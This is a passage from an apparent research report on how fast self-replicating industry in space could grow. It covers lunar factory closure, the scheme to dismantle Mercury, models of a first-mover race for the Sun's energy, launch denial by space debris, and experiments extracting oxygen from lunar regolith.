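None of the three changes is extreme, but together they slow the set elevenfold. The scheme could still work, but its timetable is of little use until someone has measured these rates on working machines.

Metzger and colleagues expect the mature industry to triple every year and to pass the energy use of the United States 11 years after the fifth generation. They warn that the first nation to control it would have a "perpetual lead". By the head-start formula, a one-year lead at that pace would give the leader 75 per cent of the total. If industry took 41 months to double, the leader's share would be only 55 per cent.

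### Why the last few per cent matter

In the first set, electronics make up about 5 per cent of the mass. An industry that made everything else locally would therefore have 95 per cent closure, but its imports would grow as fast as the industry itself. A 100-tonne seed that doubled every year would import 5 tonnes in its first year, 2,560 tonnes in its tenth and 2.6 million tonnes in its twentieth.

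Suppose the Leader can land 10,000 tonnes a year, whatever the industry's size. At 95 per cent closure, those imports allow 200,000 tonnes of new equipment a year. The industry reaches that rate after about 11 years, then adds the same amount every year instead of continuing to double. Wear slows growth further, because replacements also need imported parts. If a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, growth stops at 2 million tonnes, when replacements use up all the imports.

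| Closure | Yearly doubling ends after | Largest possible industry |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 years | 1 million tonnes |
| 95% | 11 years | 2 million tonnes |
| 99% | 13 years | 10 million tonnes |
| 99.9% | 17 years | 100 million tonnes |

Ten times the launch capacity would allow only 3.3 more years of doubling. Even 100 million tonnes, spread out as iron sheet half a millimetre thick at Earth's distance from the Sun, would catch only about 35 trillion watts of sunlight, less than twice the world's present energy supply. A Leader that wanted a large part of the Sun's output would therefore need to make essentially everything in space.

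NASA's study shows why that is difficult. For each element, it calculates how much soil the factory must process to make a kilogram of machinery:

R = O / (E × I)

O is the element's share of the finished machine, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the plant recovers, which NASA assumes is 0.93. Iron makes up 13 per cent of the soil on the lunar plains, so a machine that is 30 per cent iron needs 2.4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Copper makes up 14 parts per million, so a machine that is 1 per cent copper would need about 750 kilograms.

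NASA finds that the first 90 per cent of closure takes between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Full closure takes nearly 3,000 kilograms if the factory uses the same 84 elements as American industry, but only 45 if engineers design it around 18 elements. The lunar factory avoids copper, for example, by using aluminium wire with basalt insulation.

Some scarce elements are harder to do without. Oils, plastics and rubber seals consist largely of carbon and hydrogen, which make up 104 and 55 parts per million of lunar soil. NASA's acid process uses fluorine, at 174 parts per million, so the plant would have to recycle nearly all of it. Metzger and colleagues plan to get carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen from ice near the lunar poles, but they call this supply limited and want to move industry to the asteroids as soon as possible. Turyshev calculates that producing 100 tonnes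 of water a year would take 2,500 tonnes of ground containing 5 per cent ice, or 12,500 tonnes at 1 per cent.

Electronics are difficult for a different reason. Silicon is abundant on the Moon, and chips need only traces of dopants, the elements such as boron and phosphorus that give silicon its electrical properties. But the silicon has to be extremely pure, and the machines that print circuits on it are among the most complicated that people make. Ball bearings and precision instruments raise similar problems. NASA calls all of these "vitamin parts." They weigh little, so it makes sense to import them at first, but the machinery for making them is heavy and needs precise parts of its own.

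Turyshev doesn't think today's reliance on imports rules out local manufacture, but expects it to take decades longer to renew a broad range of industrial equipment locally than to set up the first resource plants. In one example, a lunar or planetary plant that doesn't reproduce itself makes 100 tonnes of goods a year, using imported materials equal to a tenth of its output. Over ten years, including a three-year start-up, it cuts deliveries from Earth from 1,000 tonnes to 419.

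### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm to capture the Sun's whole output and use it to launch probes to other galaxies. A square kilometre of solar panels on the planet powers the first mines and an electric launcher, which sends the mined material into orbit. Factories there turn it into collectors that beam power back to Mercury for more mining and launches.

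"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that a third of the sunlight falling on the solar collectors reaches Mercury as usable energy, that a tenth of that energy goes into lifting material off the planet, and that half of the material is suitable for making more collectors. Each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors in the right orbit. On these assumptions, Mercury would be fully dismantled in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years.

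The schedule depends mainly on the factories rather than on energy. At Mercury's distance, one square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts, of which 300 go to lifting material. Lifting each kilogram takes 9 megajoules, so a square metre of collector raises just over a tonne a year. Half of that, spread at 3.9 kilograms per square metre, makes about 135 square metres of new collector. A collector can therefore lift the material for another of the same size in less than three days, but each cycle also includes a five-year wait for the factories.

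If A is the collector area and τ is the processing time in years, the loop follows

dA/dt = 135 × A(t − τ)

Solving this for different processing times gives the following schedules.

| Processing time | Eventual doubling time | Time to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15 months | 63 years |
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 36 years |
| 2 years | 4 months | 17 years |
| 1 year | 2.3 months | 10 years |
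| 6 months | 6 weeks | 6 years |
| 1 month | 12 days | 1.7 years |

The time in the five-year row is four or five years longer than Armstrong and Sandberg's result, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the exact figures. The collector area doubles much faster than once every five years because each batch of collectors is far larger than the one before. In the five-year case, an observer would see very little for the first 25 years, and half of Mercury disappears in the last eight or nine months.

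The schedule includes energy for refining. It budgets about 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of finished collector, near the middle of the 16 to 101 that Turyshev calculates for parts from Metzger's first set. It leaves out the mass of the mines, refineries and launchers that the industry would also have to build. By the same equation, putting half of the usable material into that equipment would add about four years to the schedule, and putting in nine tenths would add about 20.

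The starting equipment is also heavier than it looks. If the first square kilometre of panels is as light as the later collectors, it weighs 3,900 tonnes, not counting any mines or factories. Starting with only 100 tonnes of panels would add less than four years to the schedule.

### Getting rid of the heat

A stronger objection is heat. Near the end of the schedule, the swarm would beam a large part of the Sun's output to a small planet. The online essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that a surface receiving all of the Sun's power would settle at about 97,000 kelvin. The most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 kelvin.

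The essay uses this to calculate how fast Mercury could be dismantled. A surface of area A at temperature T radiates σAT⁴ watts, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Removing all of Mercury's mass takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and the essay assumes that launching it produces an equal amount of waste heat. The table gives the resulting times for the whole planet and for 1/500 of it, which would be enough if the collectors were films 0.001 mm thick instead of 0.5 mm.

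| Surface temperature | Whole planet | 1/500 of the planet |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 K (the best materials melt) | 53 years | 2 months |
| 3,000 K (rock and iron boil) | 170 years | 7 months |
| 2,000 K (rock and iron melt) | 850 years | 3 years |
| 1,000 K | 13,600 years | 45 years |

The 31-year schedule for dismantling the whole planet fails by a wide margin at temperatures that machines could plausibly survive. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the energy lifts material, which would make these times nine times longer if all the waste heat stayed on Mercury. But they say the most likely collector is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by stiffer struts, which add mass and make the last column a lower limit. Even so, thin collectors would remove most of the difficulty, and moving the refining into orbit would help further.

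Placing the swarm closer to the Sun would also save material. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) puts its collectors at ten times the Sun's radius and estimates that capturing 1 per cent of the Sun's output would take 0.7 per cent of Mercury's mass. By simple geometry, that mass is enough for a complete shell half a millimetre thick at that distance, so capturing 1 per cent of the light might need only a hundredth as much. However, the collectors would have to survive sunlight about 460 times as strong as at Earth.

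The other solution is to mine asteroids, as the essay on Mercury suggests. Asteroids have weaker gravity than Mercury and much more surface per tonne from which to lose heat. The whole asteroid belt has less than 1 per cent of Mercury's mass, but that is enough for a swarm made of thin films or a swarm close to the Sun.

### Wear, darkness and distance

Machines also wear out, and lunar dust would speed this up by grinding at joints and settling on solar panels. Turyshev writes the growth rate of an industry as βu − δ, where u is the amount of new plant that each unit of plant makes in a year, β is the share that goes back into growth, and δ is the fraction of plant that wears out each year. Suppose everything goes back into growth, new machines start work at once, and a fifth of the equipment wears out each year. At the output that Metzger and colleagues published, wear lengthens the doubling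 time only from 2.6 to 2.8 months. In Turyshev's weakest case, the doubling time rises from a little over two years to seven and a half, and the industry would shrink if three tenths of the equipment wore out each year.

Wear has almost no effect on growth when equipment replicates quickly, but it may prevent growth entirely when replication is slow. Metzger and colleagues allow for heavy wear by retiring most equipment after each two-year generation, but they rely on faster output to make up for it.

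A finished swarm would need upkeep too. *Ground to Dust* (2025) finds that collisions eventually destroy swarms whose builders have gone. Active steering could prevent this, but it uses propellant, and repair and recycling lose some material as fine dust that sunlight pushes away. These losses matter over millions of years, so they affect how long an owner could keep a swarm but have little effect on who could build one first.

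A solar-powered lunar factory away from the poles loses half its output to darkness. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that machines could instead build nuclear reactors from lunar materials, modelled on Magnox, an early British design. That would let NASA's factory work through the night and replicate in one calendar year instead of two. Fuel would be hard to get from ordinary lunar soil, which by NASA's figures contains 0.8 parts per million of uranium and 2.5 of thorium. A tonne of thorium would take over 400,000 tonnes of soil, and a tonne of uranium about three times as much.

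Distance also limits how fast the industry can grow. Metzger and colleagues plan to extend it beyond the Moon by sending six ships with 72 tonnes of equipment to the asteroid belt, using about 1,400 tonnes of propellant made on the Moon. An industry that doubles every six months would miss at least two doublings during a flight of more than a year. Metals and ices are also most common in different parts of the solar system, and shipping them between regions would slow each round of copying. An industry at Mercury would be more compact, but each collector would still need time to reach its place in an orbit that takes 88 days. The one-month processing time in the last row of the Mercury schedule is less than half an orbit, and every step has to fit within it.

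### What advanced AI would change

Labour and control were serious obstacles for the older designs, and AI would remove most of these obstacles. NASA's factory needed software that nobody in 1980 could write, although its whole memory requirement, 272 gigabits, would now fit on a phone. Metzger and colleagues planned years of remote control from Earth, with a signal delay of about 2.5 seconds. They also found that robots three times slower than expected would raise the launch mass from 41 to 83 tonnes, because Earth would have to send more of them, while robots three times faster would cut it to 12 tonnes. The Leader could start with these faster robots.

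AI could also improve the designs by looking for machines that use fewer elements, working out how to make chips in smaller plants, and testing thousands of variations before anything left Earth. This could raise closure and shorten processing time, the two quantities that matter most in the models. But AI can't increase the amount of copper in lunar soil, make a surface radiate more heat at the same temperature, or shorten Mercury's orbit.

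Energy also sets a minimum replication time. This is the energy needed to make a kilogram of equipment divided by the power available per kilogram. Metzger's first set has about 8 watts per kilogram and, on the published assumptions, uses 16 kilowatt-hours to make each kilogram of parts. Even with unlimited labour, it would need 80 days of continuous sunlight to make its own mass. To cut this to a month, AI would have to find lighter power sources or processes that use less energy. Thin collectors near Mercury produce far more power for their mass, so they generate the energy used to make them in under three days, and replication there is limited by the speed of the factories rather than by energy.

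*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the number of robots could double within months, and that industry might one day double as quickly as fruit flies reproduce. Flies show that matter can copy itself in days, but they grow on sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, while a lunar factory has to start with rock. NASA's study makes the same point with a robot that copies itself by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. Such a robot would replicate in seconds because others would have already built nearly all of the copy.

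## Strategic models: catching up with or blocking a first mover

The engineering models describe a single industry growing without interference. In a real contest, rivals could send their own seeds, try to stop the Leader's, or bargain for a share. Jordan Stone, who thinks a weaker party might use space to overtake the strongest economy, has modelled a simple version of this contest in which two parties build Dyson swarms around the Sun.

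### A race between two swarms

Stone tried variations on Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to dismantle Mercury, such as using asteroids instead, placing the collectors nearer the Sun, allowing for refining, and changing how long each collector takes to build. Based on these trials, Stone expects a complete swarm to take between 20 and 60 years, but calls that range a subjective opinion. Stone assumes that nobody fights, so the result depends on each party's energy, technology and speed of building. Near the end of construction, after about 36 years, the first mover has roughly five times as much energy as its rival.

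A fivefold gap in energy equals 2.3 doublings. If each collector takes five years to build, the Mercury design eventually doubles its energy every 8.5 months, so the gap implies a head start of about 20 months. The first mover would then have 83 per cent of the two swarms' combined energy. With a one-year head start, it would have 2.7 times as much energy as its rival, or 73 per cent of the total.

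Stone's claim that 0.1 per cent of a swarm would generate 700 million times as much energy as Earth is also wrong. A thousandth of the Sun's output is about 19 billion times humanity's current energy use and 2.2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so the figure matches neither. Even if the collectors turned only a third of the light into usable energy, they would supply over 6 billion times current use. Correcting the figure helps Stone's argument because it makes a small piece of a swarm look more valuable.

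Stone is right that this first thousandth takes most of the time. The first mover reaches it only ten doublings before the end. On a 36-year schedule, a rival would then have about seven years left to act, even though 99.9 per cent of the Sun's light would still be unclaimed.

Stone estimates how much a second party would have to spend at the outset to catch up with the first mover. After four years of growth, the first mover's collector area is about 80 times its initial size, and after five years about 150 times. In Stone's example, a rival would have to spend $40 billion to match a project that began with $500 million four years earlier. Steady doubling every 8.5 months gives multiples of about 50 and 130, so Stone's four-year figure is somewhat high and the five-year figure is close.

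A large state could raise $40 billion, which is 0.01% of Davidson's $400 trillion estimate for the world's physical capital. Stone worries that building and launching so much equipment might take too long, while the first mover keeps growing. At the same steady doubling rate, the cost would pass $1 trillion after nearly eight years. For several years, then, rivals could still regain the lead by spending enough, if they knew the race had begun and had enough rockets.

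A rival has much less time to respond if factories work faster. Stone considers five years per collector far too slow for robots directed by advanced AI and guesses that days or weeks might be enough. At one month per collector, the Mercury schedule takes 1.7 years, so a rival 20 months late would arrive as the first mover was finishing. Stone expects some other shortage to slow growth before that, perhaps of a rare material for onboard computers or of argon for the engines.

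Stone thinks construction could begin between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when transformative AI arrives. This is a personal judgement, and it is slightly inconsistent with Stone's other remark that the race could start within 5 to 20 years. Stone also guesses that events on Earth will determine about 70 per cent of humanity's long-term direction and the contest for the Sun about 30 per cent. These percentages are not based on a calculation either.

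### Why a rival would start late

One critic accepts that a one-year gap would decide the race, but argues that this is why no such gap would arise. Machines that can copy themselves in space could also do it on Earth, so everyone who had them would already be expanding as fast as possible. The critic compares waiting a year to the United States deciding not to grow for a century.

This is a good reply where rivals have the same technology. It doesn't help a rival that lacks it, and the Leader is by definition the first to automate. Sytsma simulated gaps of this kind, with head starts of 3 to 24 months. At Stone's pace, a rival six months behind would end up with 38 per cent of the energy, and a rival two years behind with about 12 per cent. The length of the AI gap therefore matters more than anyone's willingness to wait.

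Stone suggests other reasons for a delay. Rivals might be fighting for survival on Earth and have nothing to spare for space. The first mover might spend a sum that everyone else considers reckless. Or it might already own mines and factories in space, as in Stone's illustrative story. In it, the United States and others build lunar bases, an asteroid mining industry follows, and one or two companies come to dominate it. One of them then starts making solar collectors, and its existing equipment and claims give it a lead of about five years.

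A five-year lead is about seven doublings at Stone's pace, enough for a share of more than 99 per cent. But the company builds most of that lead before the race starts, in an ordinary business that others could also have entered. The story works only if one company finds asteroid mining attractive enough to do on a large scale while governments find it too unattractive to pursue, even though many of them would by then have capable AI and robots.

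### Scarce sites and stolen sunlight

Compounding would work the same way on Earth. Davidson has asked Stone whether anything about the solar system favours whoever gets there first, and the scarcity of good sites may be one such factor. Few places near the lunar poles have both sunlight most of the time and ice nearby for a factory to use. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, describes a similar case closer to Earth, where orbital data centres would gather 500 to 600 kilometres up, in an orbit that stays in sunlight by following the line between day and night. Launch sites for that orbit are also scarce, since rockets ideally need a clear path north or south over the sea.

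The argument is weaker farther from Earth. A sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance has about 550 million times the area of Earth's surface, and a rival that finds one asteroid occupied can go to another. Mercury is a partial exception because it can shed only so much heat, and an industry that used all of that capacity would leave no room for a second one.

Good sites matter most if they let machines copy themselves faster, since a lasting advantage in growth rate eventually outweighs any head start. Nobody has measured how growth rates would differ between sites, because none of them has any industry yet.

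Positions close to the Sun could also become scarce. Stone notes that one party could place its collectors closer to the Sun and block the light to a rival's swarm farther out. The rival could then move closer still, and the two could keep leapfrogging each other until the heat became too hard to get rid of or the materials melted. Whoever had the best design might end up with nearly all the sunlight, so Stone thinks shading makes it less likely that several parties would share the Sun.

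However, this dynamic rewards whoever is closest to the Sun, who may not be the first to arrive. Sunlight's intensity is inversely proportional to the square of the distance from the Sun, so a rival with a fifth of the Leader's collector area would catch the same power at 45 per cent of the distance. If the Leader's swarm orbits at Earth's distance, a flat black sheet there, radiating from both faces, would settle at about 330 kelvin, and the rival's would settle at about 495. That is hot for electronics but far below the melting point of aluminium. A latecomer with collectors that tolerate the heat could therefore erase a fivefold lead in collector area and shade the Leader's swarm.

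Shading also does little until late in the race. Collectors that cover 1 per cent of the Sun block, on average, 1 per cent of the light to everyone behind them. Shading becomes a serious weapon only when someone has covered a large part of the Sun, and by then the parties' sizes may already have decided the contest.

### Hiding the start

Secrecy would lengthen a head start, because rivals can't respond to a project they don't know about. Stone imagines a company passing off its first collectors as the power supply for an asteroid mine. Thin collectors turned edge-on to Earth would be very hard to see, and the Sun's glare would hide work on the far side of Earth's orbit. Stone is only about 20 per cent sure that anyone could hide such a project, and doubts that the secrecy would last long.

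Another critic finds the whole idea implausible because most of the technology doesn't exist. The critic compares today's separate, poorly funded projects to a medieval blacksmith trying to become a modern battery factory. Closing that gap quickly would take a joint programme bigger than Apollo, which would be hard to keep secret.

AI could make the research easier to hide. According to a comment on Forethought's essay about outgrowing the world, leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did all the sensitive work, because no human would know the secrets. But the Leader would still have to launch its seed, and launches are visible. At Stone's pace, one hidden year makes catching up 2.7 times as expensive and four hidden years make it about 50 times as expensive, but concealment also gets harder because by the fourth year there is about 50 times as much to hide.

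### Closing off space

A Leader might instead try to stop its rivals from leaving Earth. Fin Moorhouse studied one way of doing this in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), which asks whether debris in low orbit could make the passage too dangerous. Moorhouse gives the chance that a rocket fails on the way through as

1 − e^(−nσvT)

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the area the rocket presents to them, v is their relative speed, and T is the time the crossing takes. The crossing takes only about eight minutes, while a satellite stays among the debris for years. With today's debris, Moorhouse estimates one destroyed rocket in every two million launches.

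Collisions between satellites could make this much worse, because every collision creates fragments that cause more collisions. A runaway chain of these collisions is called Kessler syndrome. In Moorhouse's most pessimistic accidental case, a rocket crossing low orbit would hit 0.25 dangerous fragments on average. About 78 per cent of rockets would still get through, so each successful launch would cost about 28 per cent more. A typical satellite would be hit by around 100 of these fragments a year. Accidental debris could therefore ruin low orbit for satellites without stopping rockets from leaving Earth.

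Deliberate pollution is more worrying, since the number of launches needed for one success grows exponentially with the expected number of collisions. At ten collisions per crossing, a rival would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance that one got through. Shielding scales better than repeated launches. If it stopped 99 per cent of dangerous fragments, it would cut the ten expected collisions to 0.1, and 90 per cent of rockets would survive. Moorhouse thinks shielding this good is quite feasible and that rockets could probably get through in the end, though the essay is a rough research note with uncertain numbers.

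The strategy also has a political weakness. It makes sense only for a party that already has a self-sustaining industry beyond Earth, and everyone else would see it happening. They could attack the Leader on Earth, or launch whatever they had ready before access to space was blocked. Those craft wouldn't need to found their own economy, because it would be enough to delay the Leader's. A Leader strong enough to defeat the resulting coalition could dominate the world directly, so it would gain little from going through space first. In *Could space debris block access to outer space?*, an online discussion of the essay, Moorhouse says the problem turned out to matter much less for long-run strategy than it first seemed, though the world probably still underrates it.

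That verdict applies to debris, and Moorhouse did not study direct interference with launches, which might work far better. Armed forces already consider this kind of interference. Fox (2026), in *An Opportunity of Global Significance for the US Space Force*, quotes the Space Force's definition of space control, which includes denying an adversary the freedom to operate. Whether a state could lawfully do this in peacetime is a separate question. The Ploughshares Monitor's *Freedom in outer space at risk* (2025) argues that military superiority could come to determine who has access to space, and that when access depends on weapons, many parties lose it altogether.

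Moorhouse also points out that a Leader could take most of the resources by largely peaceful means, without blocking its rivals' launches, if it grows faster than they do.

### Whether the Leader could hold what it builds

A first mover gains little from a head start if rivals can destroy what it has built. Leicht, writing about orbital data centres, argues that space favours attack because nobody can hide a satellite or put it in a bunker. If one state used these data centres for something that others considered intolerably dangerous, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, the others might be able to stop it just by threatening to destroy them. The same threat could deter a resource grab while the Leader still had few mines and collectors.

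Leicht sees two ways this could fail. One country might gain such a lead in launch capacity that it could put up satellites faster than its rivals could build weapons against them. And attacking an established monopolist would fill low orbit with debris, so its rivals might have to choose between accepting its terms and losing their own access to space. Leicht reluctantly proposes that more countries hold anti-satellite weapons on Earth. Threatening to ruin low orbit for everyone deters well because doing so would hurt whoever has the most satellites, though the threat could also make orbital computing uninsurable.

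Moorhouse's estimates suggest that the debris problem is narrower than Leicht fears. Debris could protect a monopoly on orbital computing by keeping rivals from running satellites in low orbit. It would do much less to protect a monopoly on the solar system, because a rocket bound for the Moon or an asteroid would probably get through. A country that had attacked the Leader's satellites could still send a seed farther out.

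The concern about launch capacity is harder to dismiss. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) links reusable rockets, learning by doing and vertical integration to increasing returns, which lead to market concentration. Moorhouse cites an estimate that SpaceX's launch costs have fallen by 61 per cent with each doubling of its total launches. If every company learned only from its own launches, one with four times as many launches as its rival would pay about 15 per cent as much per kilogram. It could send a larger seed for the same money and replace losses more cheaply. In practice, rivals would copy some of what it had learned, which would reduce this advantage.

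Growth in space would eventually have the same effect as a launch lead. Suppose the Leader has 100 units of equipment, doubling every year, and its rivals can destroy 100 units a year. If they start now, they can hold the industry at its present size indefinitely. If they wait two years, the industry has 400 units and adds 400 a year, so the same attacks only slow its growth. Threatening the industry itself therefore deters the Leader only while the industry is small, unless the rivals' capacity to attack grows as quickly.

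Distance complicates this, because an attacker could reach a factory on the Moon in days but might need years to reach one in the asteroid belt, which would give its owner time to prepare. Stone expects the first equipment in a new star system to be easy to attack, and a finished swarm to be hard to attack because the attacker has to destroy all of it. Stone guesses that a defending swarm would need about a fifth of the attacker's effort. But that guess is for swarms around different stars, where much of the defender's advantage comes from light years of separation. Two swarms around the Sun would be much closer together, and nobody knows whether the attacker or the defender would have the advantage.

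Rivals might be able to block the Leader without reaching its factories in space. At first those factories would need electronics and precision parts from Earth, so an embargo on the suppliers or a halt to launches would stop them from doubling. Even after the industry became self-sufficient, its owners, their cities and their launch sites would still be on Earth. The comment about leaks on Forethought's essay also says that a small nation could outgrow the world, but only with a sizeable head start and if others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo. Both conditions would apply to a Leader in space for as long as it had something to lose on Earth.

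If the Leader is a company, its own government could act first. Leicht notes that firms operating from the United States would remain subject to American law wherever their satellites were. But a government would have the most practical power before launch, because once the satellites were in orbit, it could do little about a defiant company except destroy its own industry's satellites or hope that the company obeyed the courts.

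In Sytsma's simulations of a leader and a follower on Earth, weak measures taken early also worked better than strong ones taken late, because the feedback loops had a smaller gap to widen. A policy that works when the leader's income is twice the follower's may fail when it is five or ten times as large. At a fivefold gap, even the strongest restrictions prevented a decisive outcome in only 12 per cent of the cases with self-improving AI, compared with over 90 per cent of those where the lead came from accumulating hardware. The model leaves out armies, alliances and third parties, so it doesn't test whether a coalition would do better.

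Rivals could most easily stop the Leader's project in its early years, but at that stage it looks like a mine or a research base, and few governments would risk a war over that. By the time its purpose is obvious, stopping it might take far more force.

### Promises not to dominate

The Leader could try to remove rivals' reason for intervening by promising to respect other countries' sovereignty, as Davidson suggests. This would not reduce the Leader's share of the resources. The loser of Stone's race would still have 17 per cent of the energy, which would be about 3 trillion times what the whole world uses now if the two swarms caught all of the Sun's light. A government that cared mainly about prosperity might be satisfied with that, but one that feared being at the Leader's mercy would not, because it would still have much less energy than the Leader.

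Such a promise is hard to believe because the Leader makes it while rivals can still stop the project but has to keep it after they can't. To convince them, the Leader would need to give up some control in advance. Leicht wants governments to have a remote off switch for computing in orbit before dangerous amounts of it are launched, but warns that the switch would itself concentrate power. A Leader could give its rivals a share in a similar switch for its factories, which would make the promise more believable but would also let any holder threaten the whole industry.

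Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a more ambitious mechanism for expansion to other stars. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a short code, including respect for other people's property. The AI could also enforce contracts. Rivals might tolerate the Leader's seeds if each carried such an enforcer. But the enforcer has to be stronger than everyone around it, and the Leader would be most likely to build it because it is ahead in AI. The paper leans against its own proposal unless there are strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the agreed code. Negotiating the code would also take time, so a Leader that waited for agreement would lose some of its lead.

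Promises also matter among allies. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Afterwards, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Countries that foresaw this might refuse to join the Leader's bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and the problem mostly disappears if the Leader is a single country, whose government can stop part of the country from breaking away.

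### When a small lead becomes a large share

The Leader's effective lead is the time between its first working factory and a rival's. If rivals take six months to recognise what is happening and another year to land a seed of equal size, they start 18 months behind. If industry in space doubles every three years, that delay gives the Leader 59 per cent of it. The share rises to 74 per cent with yearly doubling and 99.8 per cent with doubling every two months. An ordinary political delay is therefore enough for near-total control only if the machines copy themselves within a few months.

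With slower machines, the Leader's success depends on more conditions. Its rivals have to hold back for several years or lack the rockets to send a larger seed. Its industry has to become independent of Earth before anyone cuts off its supplies, and has to outgrow whatever rivals can destroy. Slow doubling delays both and gives rivals more time to notice and respond. An industry that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in its first year, which makes all of these conditions easier to meet.

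But a Leader with such machines could also use them on Earth, and might dominate the world economy before the seed had done much. Space itself turns a small lead into a large share only if rivals are still close to the Leader on Earth but fall a year or two behind in space, and the Leader's industry there grows so fast in that time that they can't catch up.

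## Experiments with materials, power and manufacturing in space

Engineers have built and tested some of the machines that a seed would need, mostly one at a time, for steps ranging from extracting elements to assembling finished parts. Estimates of how fast machines could copy themselves in space still come only from calculations.

### Separating the soil

Lunar soil is about 45 per cent oxygen by mass, chemically bound to metals and silicon. Extracting the oxygen leaves the metals and silicon, so one reactor could supply both rocket propellant and raw material for machines. Nearly all tests of this process use simulant, which is crushed rock from Earth blended to resemble lunar soil.

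One method melts the soil and passes an electric current through it to release oxygen. *Large-Scale Demonstration of Molten Regolith Electrolysis for Oxygen Production* (Toro Medina, Meier and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in late 2024 by NASA's Kennedy Space Center and the Houston company Lunar Resources. Their LR-1 reactor held 25 kilograms of simulant in a vacuum chamber and made an average of 0.07 kilograms of oxygen an hour for nine hours. *Zapping Moon Dirt With Electricity Could Keep Future Astronauts Breathing* (Tomaswick, 2026) calls this the first successful mass production of oxygen by this method. The reactor made about 630 grams in total, enough for one person to breathe for 18 hours but less than 6 per cent of the oxygen in the simulant.

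Each kilogram of oxygen extracted leaves 3.5 kilograms of iron if it comes from iron oxide, or 0.9 kilograms of silicon if it comes from silica. Running non-stop, LR-1 would produce between 0.5 and 2.1 tonnes of these materials a year. A 10-tonne seed that needed its own mass of these materials in a year would require 5 to 19 such reactors, and a 100-tonne seed about 50 to 190. Building that many reactors seems manageable, but keeping them running is harder because each would be in contact with molten rock for the whole year, about a thousand times longer than the test.

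The material also has to come out of the reactor in a usable form. Meier and colleagues describe it as something to recover from the molten slag, and NASA mentions solar panels as a possible use. Iron and silicon were the main products in laboratory work by Katherine Faber and colleagues, but they were trying to make oxygen easier to collect, since it forms bubbles that cling to the electrode. They succeeded with a hollow electrode whose ceramic shell lets oxygen through. But the shell contains yttrium and zirconium, and platinum carries the current, so a lunar factory would probably import its electrodes at first.

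Bubbles are a bigger problem for electrolysis in weak gravity because they rise more slowly. In 2022 Bethany Lomax and colleagues published results from a centrifuge on aircraft flights that briefly reproduced lunar gravity. Under those conditions, electrolysis produced about 11 per cent less oxygen for the same power. The loss on the Moon could be larger, because the experiments used a water-based liquid and molten rock is much thicker.

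Sierra Space, an American company, uses carbon and concentrated light instead. *Environmental Testing of a Fully Automated Carbothermal Reactor for Lunar Oxygen Production* (Haggerty, White and colleagues, 2025) describes a reactor that melts only a small patch of soil, at about 1,800 °C. The carbon combines with the oxygen in the melted soil and carries it off as gas. The loose soil around the patch holds the melt, so there is no container to crack, as happened in earlier designs and ruined them. Automatic machinery weighs the simulated lunar soil, loads it and rakes out the slag.

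The reactor completed four runs in a vacuum chamber in summer 2024, at temperatures down to −45 °C. It extracted over 20 grams of oxygen per kilowatt-hour of heat, while the initial goal was 3.5. If most of the oxygen came from silica, freeing a kilogram of silicon would take up to 57 kilowatt-hours, whereas Metzger's first set of lunar machines uses 16 for a kilogram of finished parts. This suggests that the published energy budget is optimistic, but it doesn't rule the method out, because mirrors can supply heat cheaply.

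Those runs used a laser in place of sunlight. NASA has since connected a solar concentrator, and NASA's *Sunlight Extracts Oxygen From Regolith Using Solar Chemistry* confirms that the combined system produced carbon monoxide. Further steps, which Sierra Space had demonstrated in earlier work, are needed to turn that gas into oxygen and recover the carbon. Nearly all the carbon has to be recovered because lunar soil contains so little of it.

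Heat alone can also release oxygen, without carbon or electrodes. Space Settlement Progress' *Extraction of oxygen from lunar regolith using solar pyrolysis* (2026) describes an experiment on a 3.38-gram pellet of simulant in thin argon. At 380 watts the pellet began to melt but gave off no oxygen. Steady production started only at 1,200 to 1,460 watts, when the pellet reached about 1,800 °C. This method needs the fewest supplies from Earth but is the furthest from industrial scale.

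### Work with real extraterrestrial material

MOXIE, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover, made 122 grams of oxygen on Mars between 2021 and 2023, according to NASA. At its best rate of 12 grams an hour, the 17-kilogram instrument would have needed two months to make its own weight in oxygen. It used carbon dioxide from the air, so it didn't have to dig or melt anything.

Experiments with real lunar soil have used small samples on Earth. In the 1990s, Carlton Allen and colleagues at NASA heated Apollo samples in hydrogen and recovered oxygen equal to 1 to 5 per cent of their mass. The conditions that matter on the Moon have so far been tested separately:

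| Test | Material | Vacuum | Low gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR-1 reactor | Simulant | Yes | No |
| Sierra Space reactor | Simulant | Yes, outside the reaction chamber | No |
| Solar heating of a pellet | Simulant | Partial | No |
| Apollo soil in hydrogen | Real lunar soil | No | No |
| MOXIE | Martian air | No, thin atmosphere | Yes, 38% of Earth's |

Asteroid missions have brought material back to Earth but haven't processed any in space. Japan's Hayabusa2 returned 5.4 grams from the asteroid Ryugu in 2020, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx returned 121.6 grams from Bennu in 2023, seven years after launch. Ten tonnes would be about 80,000 times the mass of the Bennu sample.

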